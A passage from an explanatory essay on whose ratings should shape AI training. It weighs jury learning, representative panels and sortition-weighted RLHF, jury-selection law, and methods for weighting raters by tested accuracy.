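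It isn't clear how many of the changes came from the choice of jurors. In a separate test on comments with ten ratings each, jury learning predicted the average rating with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier, even though nobody had chosen those ten raters for their traits. Switching to the new software would therefore have changed some decisions regardless of who the jurors were. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that mirrored the original raters would have separated the effect of the jurors from the effect of the software.

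In the study, the error in predicting the chosen jurors' ratings fell from 1.05 to 0.62, so the verdicts reflected those jurors' opinions more faithfully. The study did not show that those opinions were right or that the new decisions were better. Judging that would require another standard, such as the reactions of the people a comment was aimed at.

Thirteen of the 16 moderators wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. When they explained why they gave some groups more or less say, seven cited relevant experience or knowledge, six cited marginalisation or historical harm, and three cited how likely a group was to recognise content that others would find toxic.

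Those reasons support different juries. If a group gets seats for its relevant experience, someone can test whether its members judge better, but if it gets them because of historical harm, accuracy may not matter. Choosing a group for the verdicts it is likely to give comes close to choosing the verdicts. The form offered only race, gender and politics, so a moderator who cared about experience had to use one of those as a stand-in.

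### Who is responsible for the jury?

Coyne classes jury learning under authority because its designers stress who should decide. But they also make an argument about evidence. They suggest that LGBTQ+ people may know more than most about transphobic comments, and compare this with giving more weight to doctors whose training suits a particular diagnosis.

Coyne thinks the two roles can be compatible. People may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because their members were drawn at random. Jury learning doesn't yet have either justification, because nobody has shown that the chosen jurors are more accurate, and although the software draws individuals at random, the operator decides which groups they come from.

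Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator who seats racist jurors, deliberately or not, will get a racist classifier. They want platforms to publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try out others. That would help, but an operator could also use the search for the smallest change that reverses a verdict to find out which seats to swap to get the answer they want.

A platform could also blame its jurors for an unpopular decision, even though it chose them and they never saw the comment. Coyne calls a similar move "responsibility laundering", where a company claims to defer to its raters but keeps most of the control. Gordon and colleagues insist that the organisation using the classifier remains responsible for the classifier's decisions.

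Small groups cause a more practical problem. The software won't let an operator choose a group with too few raters to fill the seats, so the researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions. The test set included only 54 conservative Hispanic men, for example. When the system has little data on a group, it also relies more on data from other raters, so a seat assigned to a small group might mostly reflect other people's opinions. Gordon and colleagues warn that this could erase unusual perspectives while giving operators false confidence that they had included them.

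Finally, the system needs private information about its raters, such as their sexual orientation. Someone who obtained the data might be able to link those details to a named person, and raters with rare combinations of traits would presumably be the easiest to identify. Gordon and colleagues propose warning raters about this before they take part, but don't resolve the conflict between protecting raters' privacy and being open about who is on the jury.

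### From comments to reward models

Later tests of jury learning have had mixed results. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, ran a version of it on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but in their main comparison it did much worse on Kumar and colleagues' comments, the data Gordon and colleagues had used. Xu and colleagues used a different language model to read the comments, and they report that only 40% of raters overlapped between the training and test sets. The system has little information beyond group traits about a rater who wasn't in the training set, which may explain the drop. If so, a developer who recruits ten survivors of stalking would need a fair number of ratings from each of them before giving them seats.

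*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) is the closest counterpart for language models, and it needs less data from each rater. It builds each rater's reward model as a mixture of a few shared reward functions, so adding a rater only requires estimating that rater's proportions. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Because the rule uses rankings, a juror with extreme scores can't outweigh the rest, as can happen when jury learning averages ratings.

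Freedman tested four voting rules with simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose moral outlooks she specified by hand. When all the jurors came from one century, the rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one question out of three. On gender equality, two rules favoured one answer and two favoured another. The test was small and artificial, but it suggests that when jurors disagree sharply, a developer's choice of voting rule can matter as much as its choice of jurors.

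Freedman chose jurors at random within each century, and other recent systems that give some voices more weight do not base it on lived experience either. The method in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) scores an answer separately for each person with a stake in it, then combines the scores into a single training reward. It gives the most weight to the person whose wishes are hardest to satisfy, and fixes the weights before scoring any answers. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a jury of AI models, chosen and weighted for each item by how reliable they are likely to be on it.

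In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) preserve disagreement without recording who the raters are, by training several reward models whose combined preferences match the way raters split. In their experiments, eight models together matched those splits more closely than any single model that always picks the same winner could. The method avoids collecting sensitive information, but a developer can't use it to give survivors extra seats because the system has no record of which choices were theirs.

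## The case for a representative panel with equal votes, and the lesson of jury selection

With jury learning, whoever runs the software decides which groups get seats. Supporters of a representative panel would instead match its make-up to population figures, choose its members by lottery, and give each member one vote.

A representative panel with equal votes is most attractive on questions like assisted dying. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her mother, who has motor neurone disease, would be wrong to seek help to die. Answer A calls it a reasonable choice and explains the law. Answer B sets out the arguments on each side without picking one. A developer who wants to give more weight to raters with lived experience has to decide which experience counts. A man who watched his father die in pain has relevant experience, and so does a disabled woman whose doctor once suggested, unasked,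 that her life was not worth prolonging. They may well prefer different answers, so choosing which of them gets extra votes comes close to choosing the answer.

### Why each vote might count the same

Coyne argues that raters cannot serve as evidence on questions where reasonable people persistently disagree and no fact or community standard settles them. No rater can be more accurate than another on such questions, so accuracy cannot justify extra weight. Either the designers or a panel with authority of its own must still decide. For political controversies, Coyne prefers the panel because the result affects the whole public.

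The case for letting a representative panel decide is roughly that the model will give its answer to everyone who asks, including people who would have chosen the other one, and none of them has a better claim than the rest to choose for all of them. They cannot all rate answers, so the fair substitute is a sample that resembles them, with one vote per member. Coyne draws on philosophers such as Alexander Guerrero, who would fill legislatures by lottery instead of election. Coyne also notes that people find it easier to accept losing a majority vote when there are many votes on many issues, since they can expect to win some of the others. That is less reassuring to a small group that loses nearly every vote about its own situation.

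In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He thinks power over other people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably disagree about which traits identify good judges, and can reasonably suspect that any group chosen for such traits shares biases nobody has noticed.

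The same reply works if survivors or patients replace Mill's graduates. A religious opponent of assisted dying could reasonably object to giving bereaved raters five votes each. She would have much less reason to object if wheelchair users got extra weight on whether a ramp is too steep, because anyone can check whether they are right. So the argument for equal votes has little force where a developer can show that raters with relevant experience judge a factual question better.

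Equal votes also conflict with the view, defended by Brighouse and Fleurbaey in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Someone with motor neurone disease has more at stake in how chatbots discuss assisted dying than a healthy 25-year-old does. People with less say on that question might accept this justification, since they would get more say on whatever affects them most. But it supports weighting raters by their present stakes, which often differ from their past experience. The bereaved son may have no more at stake now than anyone else, while a patient diagnosed last week has a great deal at stake and little experience. Stakes are also hard to compare, since a believer who thinks that every assisted death is a grave wrong may sincerely claim a large one.

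### Who the panel should resemble

A panel needs a population to represent, and a chatbot's users live all over the world. The best-known data for studying such a population come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used an online platform to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants answered a survey about their backgrounds and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a sliding scale. The researchers asked them to discuss their values in some conversations and topics that divide their communities in others.

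The researchers found that participants' preferences still differed within clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked some version of whether God exists. Equal authority is supposed to apply in roughly this situation.

PRISM is broader than most such datasets, but its participants all speak English and are disproportionately White, Western and educated. The researchers could match samples to census figures only in the United Kingdom and the United States, with about 300 people in each country, and only on age, ethnicity and gender.

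Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from each national sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how the rest of the sample had rated that model. Larger representative groups tended to choose better than smaller ones. In the American sample, all-male groups chose models that the population as a whole liked less.

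In another result, groups of 100 White Americans picked models that suited the whole population slightly better, on average, than those picked by representative groups of 100 Americans, although non-White people were worse off. If the aim were only to satisfy people on average, this would be a reason to seat an all-White panel, so supporters of representation need the argument from fairness. No choice pleased everyone. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite at most 45% of the time when shown alongside three other randomly chosen models.

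### Weighting raters by their chance of selection

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to train models on a representative panel. Sortition means choosing people by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies often do.

Sana and colleagues began by setting quotas so that their panel would resemble American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They allowed each group's share to differ from its target by up to a tenth of that target, so a group making up 50% of adults could have between 45% and 55% of the places. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

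Many different sets of 145 raters would meet them, so a lottery then picks one of these panels. An algorithm sets the odds so that the rater least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the second least likely, and so on. Two raters who match on all seven traits get the same chance.

The researchers then tried two kinds of training. The first used only the ratings from one panel they had drawn. The second used ratings from all 1,394 usable raters, weighting each rater by their chance of selection.

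Suppose a pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and a panel of ten needs five of each. A graduate's chance of selection is 5/80, or 6.25%, and a non-graduate's is 5/20, or 25%. In the reweighted version, each non-graduate therefore counts four times as much as each graduate, even though panel members have equal votes. Unlike extra weight for experience, this weight only brings a group up to its share of the population.

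On average, the two kinds of training aim at the same thing. If L_i is the average loss on rater i's comparisons, π_i is that rater's chance of selection and k is the size of the panel, then

average panel loss over all possible draws = (1/k) × Σ π_i × L_i

The right-hand side is the reweighted loss. Rater i sits on a fraction π_i of the panels, so over many draws her comparisons count in proportion to π_i. Because L_i is an average, a rater who completes 200 comparisons counts no more than one who completes 20. This removes the accidental weighting by number of comparisons found in Anthropic's 2022 data.

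### What the panel changed

Sana and colleagues trained versions of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They judged the results against a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 American adults helped write. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, for a total of 15,000 rankings.

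The panel-trained model beat the full-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons, while the reweighted model beat the full-pool model in only 52.0%. The table shows how many of the other four models each model beat, on average, per ranking. The researchers gave every model the same number of training steps, which determined the number of passes through the data.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Rivals beaten, out of 4 |
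|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Full pool, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (the starting model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

A broadly representative group of Americans wrote the constitution, so the test measures whether a panel chosen to represent Americans makes a model follow their rules. That is a sensible test of representation, but it doesn't show that the answers were wiser, and no human judged them.

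The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US participants, and 27 came from the United Kingdom. A married Catholic graduate in another country could fill a place meant for an American with the same traits. Yet this panel did better on American rules than the 230 raters in PRISM's US sample, which is surprising if resemblance to the American public explains the result.

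The gap between the panel and the reweighted pool is more puzzling, since their objectives match on average. Sana and colleagues suggest that the panel beat the US sample because the lottery protects people with rare combinations of traits and treats similar people alike. But the reweighted pool uses the same selection chances and gained very little.

Luck is one possible explanation, because the researchers drew only one panel and a different 145 people might have produced a better or worse model. Their margin of error for the 61.8% figure, about 1.6 points either way, reflects variation in the rankings but not in who was drawn for the panel.

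Models trained on matching objectives can also differ. Suppose one panel splits 90–10 between two answers and another of the same size splits 50–50. The best-fitting reward gaps between the answers are 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. Pooling the panels gives a 70–30 split and a gap of 0.85. Models trained on separate panels can therefore have larger reward gaps, on average, than one trained on everyone.

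Repetition may matter too. The panel's model saw each comparison about 20 times, while the full-pool models saw theirs twice. Sana and colleagues noticed that the panel's training had changed the model more, so they shortened it to about 12 passes. The model's score hardly changed, which suggests that the extra repetition was not the main cause, although 12 passes is still far more than two.

Even the reweighted pool's small advantage has more than one possible source. The full-pool baseline counted every comparison equally, so raters who made more comparisons had more influence. In the reweighted version, a rater's influence depended only on their chance of being selected. That change alone could account for some of the two-point gain. Training on several random panels of 145, drawn without quotas, would help separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.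 Training on this panel seems to have helped, but no one yet knows how much of the improvement came from its being representative.

### A fair pool, then one vote each

Courts have a much longer record of choosing ordinary people to decide for everyone else. American law treats a fair sample as part of the right to an impartial jury. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Billy Taylor's conviction in a state that called women for jury service only if they had asked in writing to serve. Women made up 53% of the people eligible in the district, but none of the 175 people called for the session that included his trial were women. The Court overturned the conviction.

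The Court's reasons resemble the argument for a representative panel. A jury brings in the community's common sense as a check on officials, and it cannot do that if large groups are missing from the pool. Serving on juries also helps the public trust the courts. The Court quoted an earlier opinion that "a distinct quality" is lost when either sex is absent, even if the verdict would often be the same, but it did not claim that women vote as a bloc.

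In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court set out a test for whether a jury pool is representative. A defendant has to show that a distinctive group's share of the pool is unreasonably small compared with its share of the community, and that the selection system causes the shortfall. Missouri let women opt out of jury service by asking. Women made up 54% of adults in the county, 26.7% of the people summoned and 14.5% of those who turned up. A developer could run the same check on its raters, and comparing a group's share at each stage would show whether recruitment, screening or drop-out caused a shortfall.

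The rule applies to the pool but not to the twelve jurors chosen from it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holland v. Illinois* (1990), a white defendant objected that the prosecutor had removed both Black people from a pool of 30. The majority held that the Sixth Amendment requires an impartial jury but not a representative one. If a group makes up a tenth of a fair pool, a random jury of twelve has about a 28% chance of including none of its members. Quotas like those of Sana and colleagues therefore require more representation than American courts do.

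A developer has good reason to demand more than a fair pool. Juries drawn from a fair pool will roughly balance out across thousands of trials, and an unusual jury decides only one case. A developer who trains on a single panel has in effect one jury for every case, so an unrepresentative panel affects every user.

### When experience counts against a juror

Lawyers can try to remove jurors in two ways. In a challenge for cause, a lawyer asks the judge to dismiss someone who cannot be impartial. In a peremptory challenge, a lawyer can remove someone without giving a reason, but only a limited number of times. Either challenge can lead to a juror's removal because of something she has lived through.

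In *United States v. Kechedzian* (2018), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed an identity theft conviction because the trial judge had kept a juror who had been a victim of identity theft and could not promise to be fair, despite repeated questions. Someone had stolen her social security number five years earlier. A developer who gives more weight to raters with lived experience would probably have given her extra votes on identity theft.

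The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Colar* (2026) is a more complicated example. Attila Colar, a Black Muslim man charged with fraud, represented himself and argued that the police had targeted him for his race and religion. One juror told the judge that he was gay, trans and non-binary, that people had thrown bottles at his head outside gay bars, and that he had lost out on housing because he was gay. The juror was furious that Colar was using discrimination as a "scapegoat" and said he could not get it out of his head. Several days later, with the trial under way, he told the judge he was over it. The judge let him serve, and the jury convicted Colar on all 44 counts. The appeals court threw out the convictions because the judge had delayed the inquiry and had not resolved the doubt about the juror's bias.

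This juror had first-hand knowledge of discrimination, and it made him less willing to listen to someone else's claim of it. One case proves nothing about people in general, but it shows why a developer shouldn't assume that experience makes a rater more sympathetic to people who report something similar, or better at judging whether they are telling the truth.

Courts do not treat experience as bias in itself. The Ninth Circuit (2025) found no general presumption against survivors of sexual assault serving as jurors. It upheld a judge's decision to keep a survivor on the jury who acknowledged that the trial might trigger an emotional reaction but committed to deciding on the evidence. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Maxwell* (2024), a juror revealed after convicting Ghislaine Maxwell of sex trafficking that he had been sexually abused as a child. He had wrongly answered "no" to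 a written question about it. The trial judge found that this was an honest mistake and that a correct answer would not have disqualified him, and the appeals court let the verdict stand. Maxwell had not objected to other jurors who disclosed similar experiences. According to Courthouse News, the trial judge also wrote that rape survivors can serve impartially in rape trials.

Courts ask whether a prospective juror can set her feelings aside and decide on the evidence. That would be an odd thing to ask of a rater who serves as a source of evidence, such as a stalking survivor, since she is consulted for what the experience taught her. A trial can ask it of jurors because survivors can testify as witnesses, lawyers can question them, and the jurors can decide how far to believe them. A rater who compares two answers has to be witness and juror at once, and nobody cross-examines her. This is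 another reason to ask experienced people for explanations, which a panel could read before it votes.

### Identity as a shortcut

Lawyers long used peremptory challenges to remove jurors based on guesses about how members of their group would vote. *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) barred prosecutors from removing jurors because of their race, and *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) extended the rule to sex. In J.E.B., a paternity case, the state had used nine of its ten challenges against men, apparently expecting them to side with the alleged father. The Supreme Court refused to let lawyers treat sex as a proxy for competence or impartiality.

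The Ninth Circuit (2026) explains how judges apply this to gender. A defendant must first point to signs that a prosecutor removed a juror for being a man or a woman. The prosecutor must then give a gender-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether the defendant has proved intentional discrimination.

Lawyers can often find a neutral reason to remove a juror, and sometimes that reason is the juror's experience. A prosecutor who removes a Black man can say that the man distrusts the police because officers have stopped him several times. Washington State changed its rules in 2018 to address this. Judges there must refuse a strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor, even if the lawyer did not mean to discriminate. They must also presume that certain reasons are invalid, including previous contact with the police, distrust of them and living in a high-crime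 neighbourhood. A similar California law has applied to criminal trials since 2022, and Arizona abolished peremptory challenges altogether that year.

These reforms protect people from losing their jury seats because of what they have lived through, but they don't give anyone an extra vote. When developers drop raters who disagree too often with the researchers, the effect is similar to a peremptory challenge, because nobody has to explain what was wrong with the disagreement. Developers could at least check whether their screening removes people with relevant experience more often than others.

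### Juries chosen for what they knew

English courts once picked some jurors for their knowledge. Medieval jurors came from the neighbourhood and often already knew something about the dispute. From the fourteenth century, a foreigner on trial could ask for a jury that was half foreign, a right Parliament abolished in 1870. In the eighteenth century Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, relied on special juries of London merchants to tell him what commercial custom was. When a woman sentenced to death said she was pregnant, the court called a jury of matrons to examine her and report whether she was.

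These are the best precedents for giving experience a formal role, and each group had a limited task. The matrons answered one factual question, and the correct answer would later become clear. The merchants reported on the customs of their own trade. The half-foreign jury gave a foreigner some assurance of fair treatment and included jurors who might understand his language and circumstances. In every case the court gave experienced people seats, as jury learning does, and each of them had one vote.

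The special jury was also open to abuse. Governments used it in trials for seditious libel, where officials helped choose the jurors. Jeremy Bentham wrote a book on the practice, *The Elements of the Art of Packing* (1821). Special jurors were paid for each case, and Bentham thought that those who wanted to sit again had a reason to please the people who picked them. Contract raters whose next job depends on the developer have much the same reason to please the developer.

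### What happens when different people sit together

Research on juries suggests that their racial make-up affects how they deliberate. *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) reports an experiment in which 29 six-person mock juries watched a video summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all White, and others had four White members and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-White ones. They also discussed more facts from the case (30 against 26) and made fewer factual errors (four against seven).

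White jurors also raised more facts and made fewer mistakes when they sat in mixed groups, so Black jurors' contributions did not fully explain the difference. Before anyone had spoken, about 34% of White jurors in mixed groups thought the defendant guilty, compared with 51% in all-White groups. Much of the benefit seems to have come from jurors knowing they would have to discuss the case with people unlike themselves.

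*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) examined more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties. The jury pool varied from day to day more or less by chance, so the study could compare pools with and without Black members. Juries convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of White defendants when the pool had no Black members, and 71% and 73% when it had at least one. Lawyers choose which jurors to strike with the whole pool in view, so a Black person in the pool could affect who else sat on the jury even without being seated. The study can't show which verdicts were correct, but a 15-point gap that disappears with so small a change in the pool is hard to explain by the trial evidence alone.

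Both studies favour mixed groups, and neither gave anyone extra votes. But a panel of raters may not get the same benefit. A White juror can be prompted to check his facts because a Black juror is across the table, whereas raters work alone. The developer gets their different votes without any discussion among them.

Equal votes also protect a minority much better on a jury than in reward model training. American criminal juries have to be unanimous to convict for a serious offence, so a single juror who notices something the others missed can hold up the verdict until they deal with it. In training, one rater among 145 has 0.7% of the total weight, and the other 144 never learn that she disagreed.

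This matters most for rare experiences, which the seven quotas of Sana and colleagues don't cover. If one adult in 100 has had a particular experience, about 23% of randomly drawn panels of 145 would include nobody who has had it. The developer could reserve two places for such people, but they would hardly change the result, because each would have only one vote and no chance to speak to the others.

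## The case for weighting tested judgement instead of biography

A developer could test how well each rater judges and give the better judges more weight, without asking about anyone's past. If people who have been stalked are better at spotting dangerous advice about stalkers, they will do better on test questions about it and earn extra weight. A caseworker who learned the same things at work will also earn it, but someone who has been stalked and judges no better than average will not.

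Weighting tested judgement only suits raters who serve as a source of evidence, because it assumes that some answers are correct. It gives weight to understanding itself, which biography can only approximate. In the earlier invented example, most of the raters who understood harassment had never been harassed, so weighting by experience missed them. The difficulty is identifying the informed raters.

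### How much weight accuracy earns

Suppose several raters say whether a piece of advice is dangerous. Each is right with a known probability p, they make their mistakes independently, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. The economists Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), worked out how to combine such votes so as to be right as often as possible. Each rater gets the weight

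w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. The reason is that a rater with 90% accuracy is nine times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as when it is no, so her "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by nine. With independent raters these multipliers combine by multiplication, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

A rater who is right 90% of the time therefore gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5 = 0.41. The rater at 90% outvotes five raters at 60%, whose combined weight is 2.03, but not six, whose combined weight is 2.43. A rater at 50% gets no weight because her vote is no better than a coin toss, and a rater at 40% gets a negative weight because the opposite of what she says is more likely to be true.

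In a group with one rater who is 90% accurate and six who are 60% accurate, equal votes produce the right answer 79% of the time, and these weights produce it 90% of the time. Nearly all of the gain comes from following the best rater, because the other six overrule her only when they all disagree with her.

The formula also shows how much more accurate a group must be to deserve a large weight. In the example about leaving a violent partner, survivors had ten times the weight of other raters. This weight is correct only if survivors are right 98% of the time when the others are right 60% of the time, or 88% when the others are right 55%.

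Smaller differences in accuracy may not justify weighting raters differently. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* describes when the best rule is a simple majority, a weighted majority or deference to a single expert. If three raters are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the best weights always give the same result as equal votes, because the two weaker raters together outweigh the stronger one. If the stronger rater improves to 85%, the best rule is to follow her judgement alone.

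In practice a developer has to estimate p, and a short test gives an unreliable estimate. A rater who is right 75% of the time will score six or less out of ten about 22% of the time, and nine or ten about 24% of the time. Luck alone could give her a weight of 0.41, from a score of six, or 2.20, from a score of nine. A perfect score would give her an infinite weight. For short tests, *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses a more cautious weight, the rater's score minus one half. A score of 90% then earns a weight of 0.4 and a score of 60% earns 0.1, so four raters who score 60% can tie with one who scores 90%.

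### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers often have thousands of ratings and no list of correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way to estimate raters' accuracy anyway. They had medical records in mind, where several people may note down different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. The method has four steps:

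1. Guess the correct answer to each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more influence to raters who seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new answers, and stop when the numbers settle.

Suppose the current estimates are that a rater flags 90% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones. If she flags a new answer, the odds that it is harmful rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and if she doesn't, they fall by a factor of 0.8/0.1, or 8. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas and recommends the method when several annotators label the same items and seem to have different biases.

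Estimating each kind of mistake separately can recover more correct labels than weighting raters by overall reliability. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters whose error rates depended on the correct answer. With three raters per item, Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates those error rates separately, recovered 88% of the correct labels, compared with 79% for both a majority vote and a vote weighted by overall reliability. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) notes that some annotators are reliable only on the rarer class. If one answer in 20 contains advice that could get someone hurt, a rater who never notices it but judges every other answer correctly still has an overall accuracy of 95%.

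The method goes wrong when most raters share a blind spot. Suppose five raters check 100 answers to questions about harassment, and 40 of the answers blame the user. All five raters notice the 20 that do so openly, but only two notice the 20 that do so subtly.

| Raters | Correct on the 80 easy answers | Correct on the 20 subtle ones | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three who miss subtle blame | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
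| Two who notice it | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |

The initial majority vote marks the 20 subtle answers as harmless. Judged against those labels, the three raters who miss subtle blame look perfect, and the other two seem to raise false alarms. Further rounds change nothing, because the three who look perfect keep outvoting the other two. If one of the three learned to notice subtle blame, the same method would label all 100 answers correctly.

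The calculation fails here because the raters' mistakes are not independent. Three people who grew up with the same myth about harassment are closer to one source of evidence than to three. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could also push many raters' choices in the same direction, and that checks based on agreement would not remove the resulting bias.

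*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) reproduced the problem on a larger scale by simulating 150 annotators, 80% from a majority and 20% from a minority, with five labels on each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid and Skene's method and four alternatives still found the majority's answers but increasingly missed the minority's. The paper's own method, which estimates a separate correct answer for each group, recovered most of both. Its estimates of annotators' competence also correlated better with their true competence (0.81) than those of MACE (0.58), a related method that assumes one correct answer per item.

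The new method assumes that everyone in a group shares one opinion. The simulated annotators largely behaved that way, so the method would probably do less well with real people. It also needs to know which group each rater belongs to, so it still relies on biography, although Ivey and colleagues point out that a developer could form the groups from patterns in the ratings instead.

Real safety ratings show a similar pattern, but it is harder to interpret. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to 123 people's ratings of chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. For 98% of the conversations, the method gave its answer a probability above 99%, even though raters had disagreed about many of them. It estimated that raters recognised a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli thinks the method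 treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. That seems likely, but Kohli concedes that the comparison used the raw spread of opinion as its standard, so it can't show which labels were right.

### Finding an informed minority by asking for predictions

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to identify a correct minority without an answer key or any information about the raters. They asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer it, then picked the answer that was more popular than predicted.

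One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people would get it wrong. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than predicted, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because both sides were about equally sure.

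The same could happen with the two answers to the woman whose senior colleague cornered her in the lift. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A, which suggests that he misread her friendliness, and predict that 90% will agree. The other 30 prefer B but predict that 75% will choose A, because they have heard that suggestion many times. A's actual share of 70% is below the average prediction of 85.5%, so the rule selects B. People who have been harassed may be unusually good at predicting such responses, since they have seen how others react to their stories. The rule would use that knowledge without anyone having to disclose what happened to them.

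Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The general knowledge study was the only one to use Mechanical Turk workers, who are probably the closest match to paid raters. On 81% of its questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which gave the rule little information to use.

According to PsyPost, Sebastian Seung, one of the rule's inventors, calls it elitist because it looks for people with expert knowledge, but also democratic because nobody decides in advance who they are. But the proof that the rule finds the best available answer assumes that people share the same background beliefs about how votes would fall in each case. If 8% of raters believe a medical myth and people expect only 4% to believe it, the myth is surprisingly popular. Raters could also enter false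 predictions to help their side, although Prelec and colleagues suggest payments that reward honesty. Each comparison also needs votes and predictions from many raters, while most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

A developer who knows the correct answers to some questions can test raters directly. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method for weighting experts this way, and governments and companies have used it for problems such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear safety. Colson and Cooke (2017) describe the method in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Besides the questions the organisers want answered, experts answer seed questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the organisers do or soon will.

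For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The method then scores her on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how well her probabilities fit the true values. About one true value in ten should fall outside her ranges, and if seven in ten do, her accuracy score is close to zero. Informativeness measures how narrow her ranges are, so she can't do well just by making them very wide. Her weight is based on the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

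Colson and Cooke compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, and Cooke's weights did better in 26 studies. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in 42. Only 133 of the 516 experts had probabilities that passed a conventional statistical test.

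They also checked whether differences between experts were just luck, by shuffling the answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times. With luck alone, the experts' real average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

This is good evidence that tests can identify better experts, though the method's inventor co-wrote both comparisons, and earlier checks were less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found an advantage for weighted combinations in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. The gain came from narrower ranges, and on new questions the weighted combinations were slightly less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.54.

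The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, researchers tested 20 experts on 16 seed questions. When they calculated the weights from different sets of 13 of those questions, eight experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of those eight ranged from no weight to all of it. A developer who tested raters on 13 comparisons about stalking could have the same problem, and would then train the model mostly on one person's opinions.

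### Status and professional credentials

Relying on people's experience and qualifications takes less effort than testing them. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) examined how well this works. In six workshops, 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health described their backgrounds, then rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their field.

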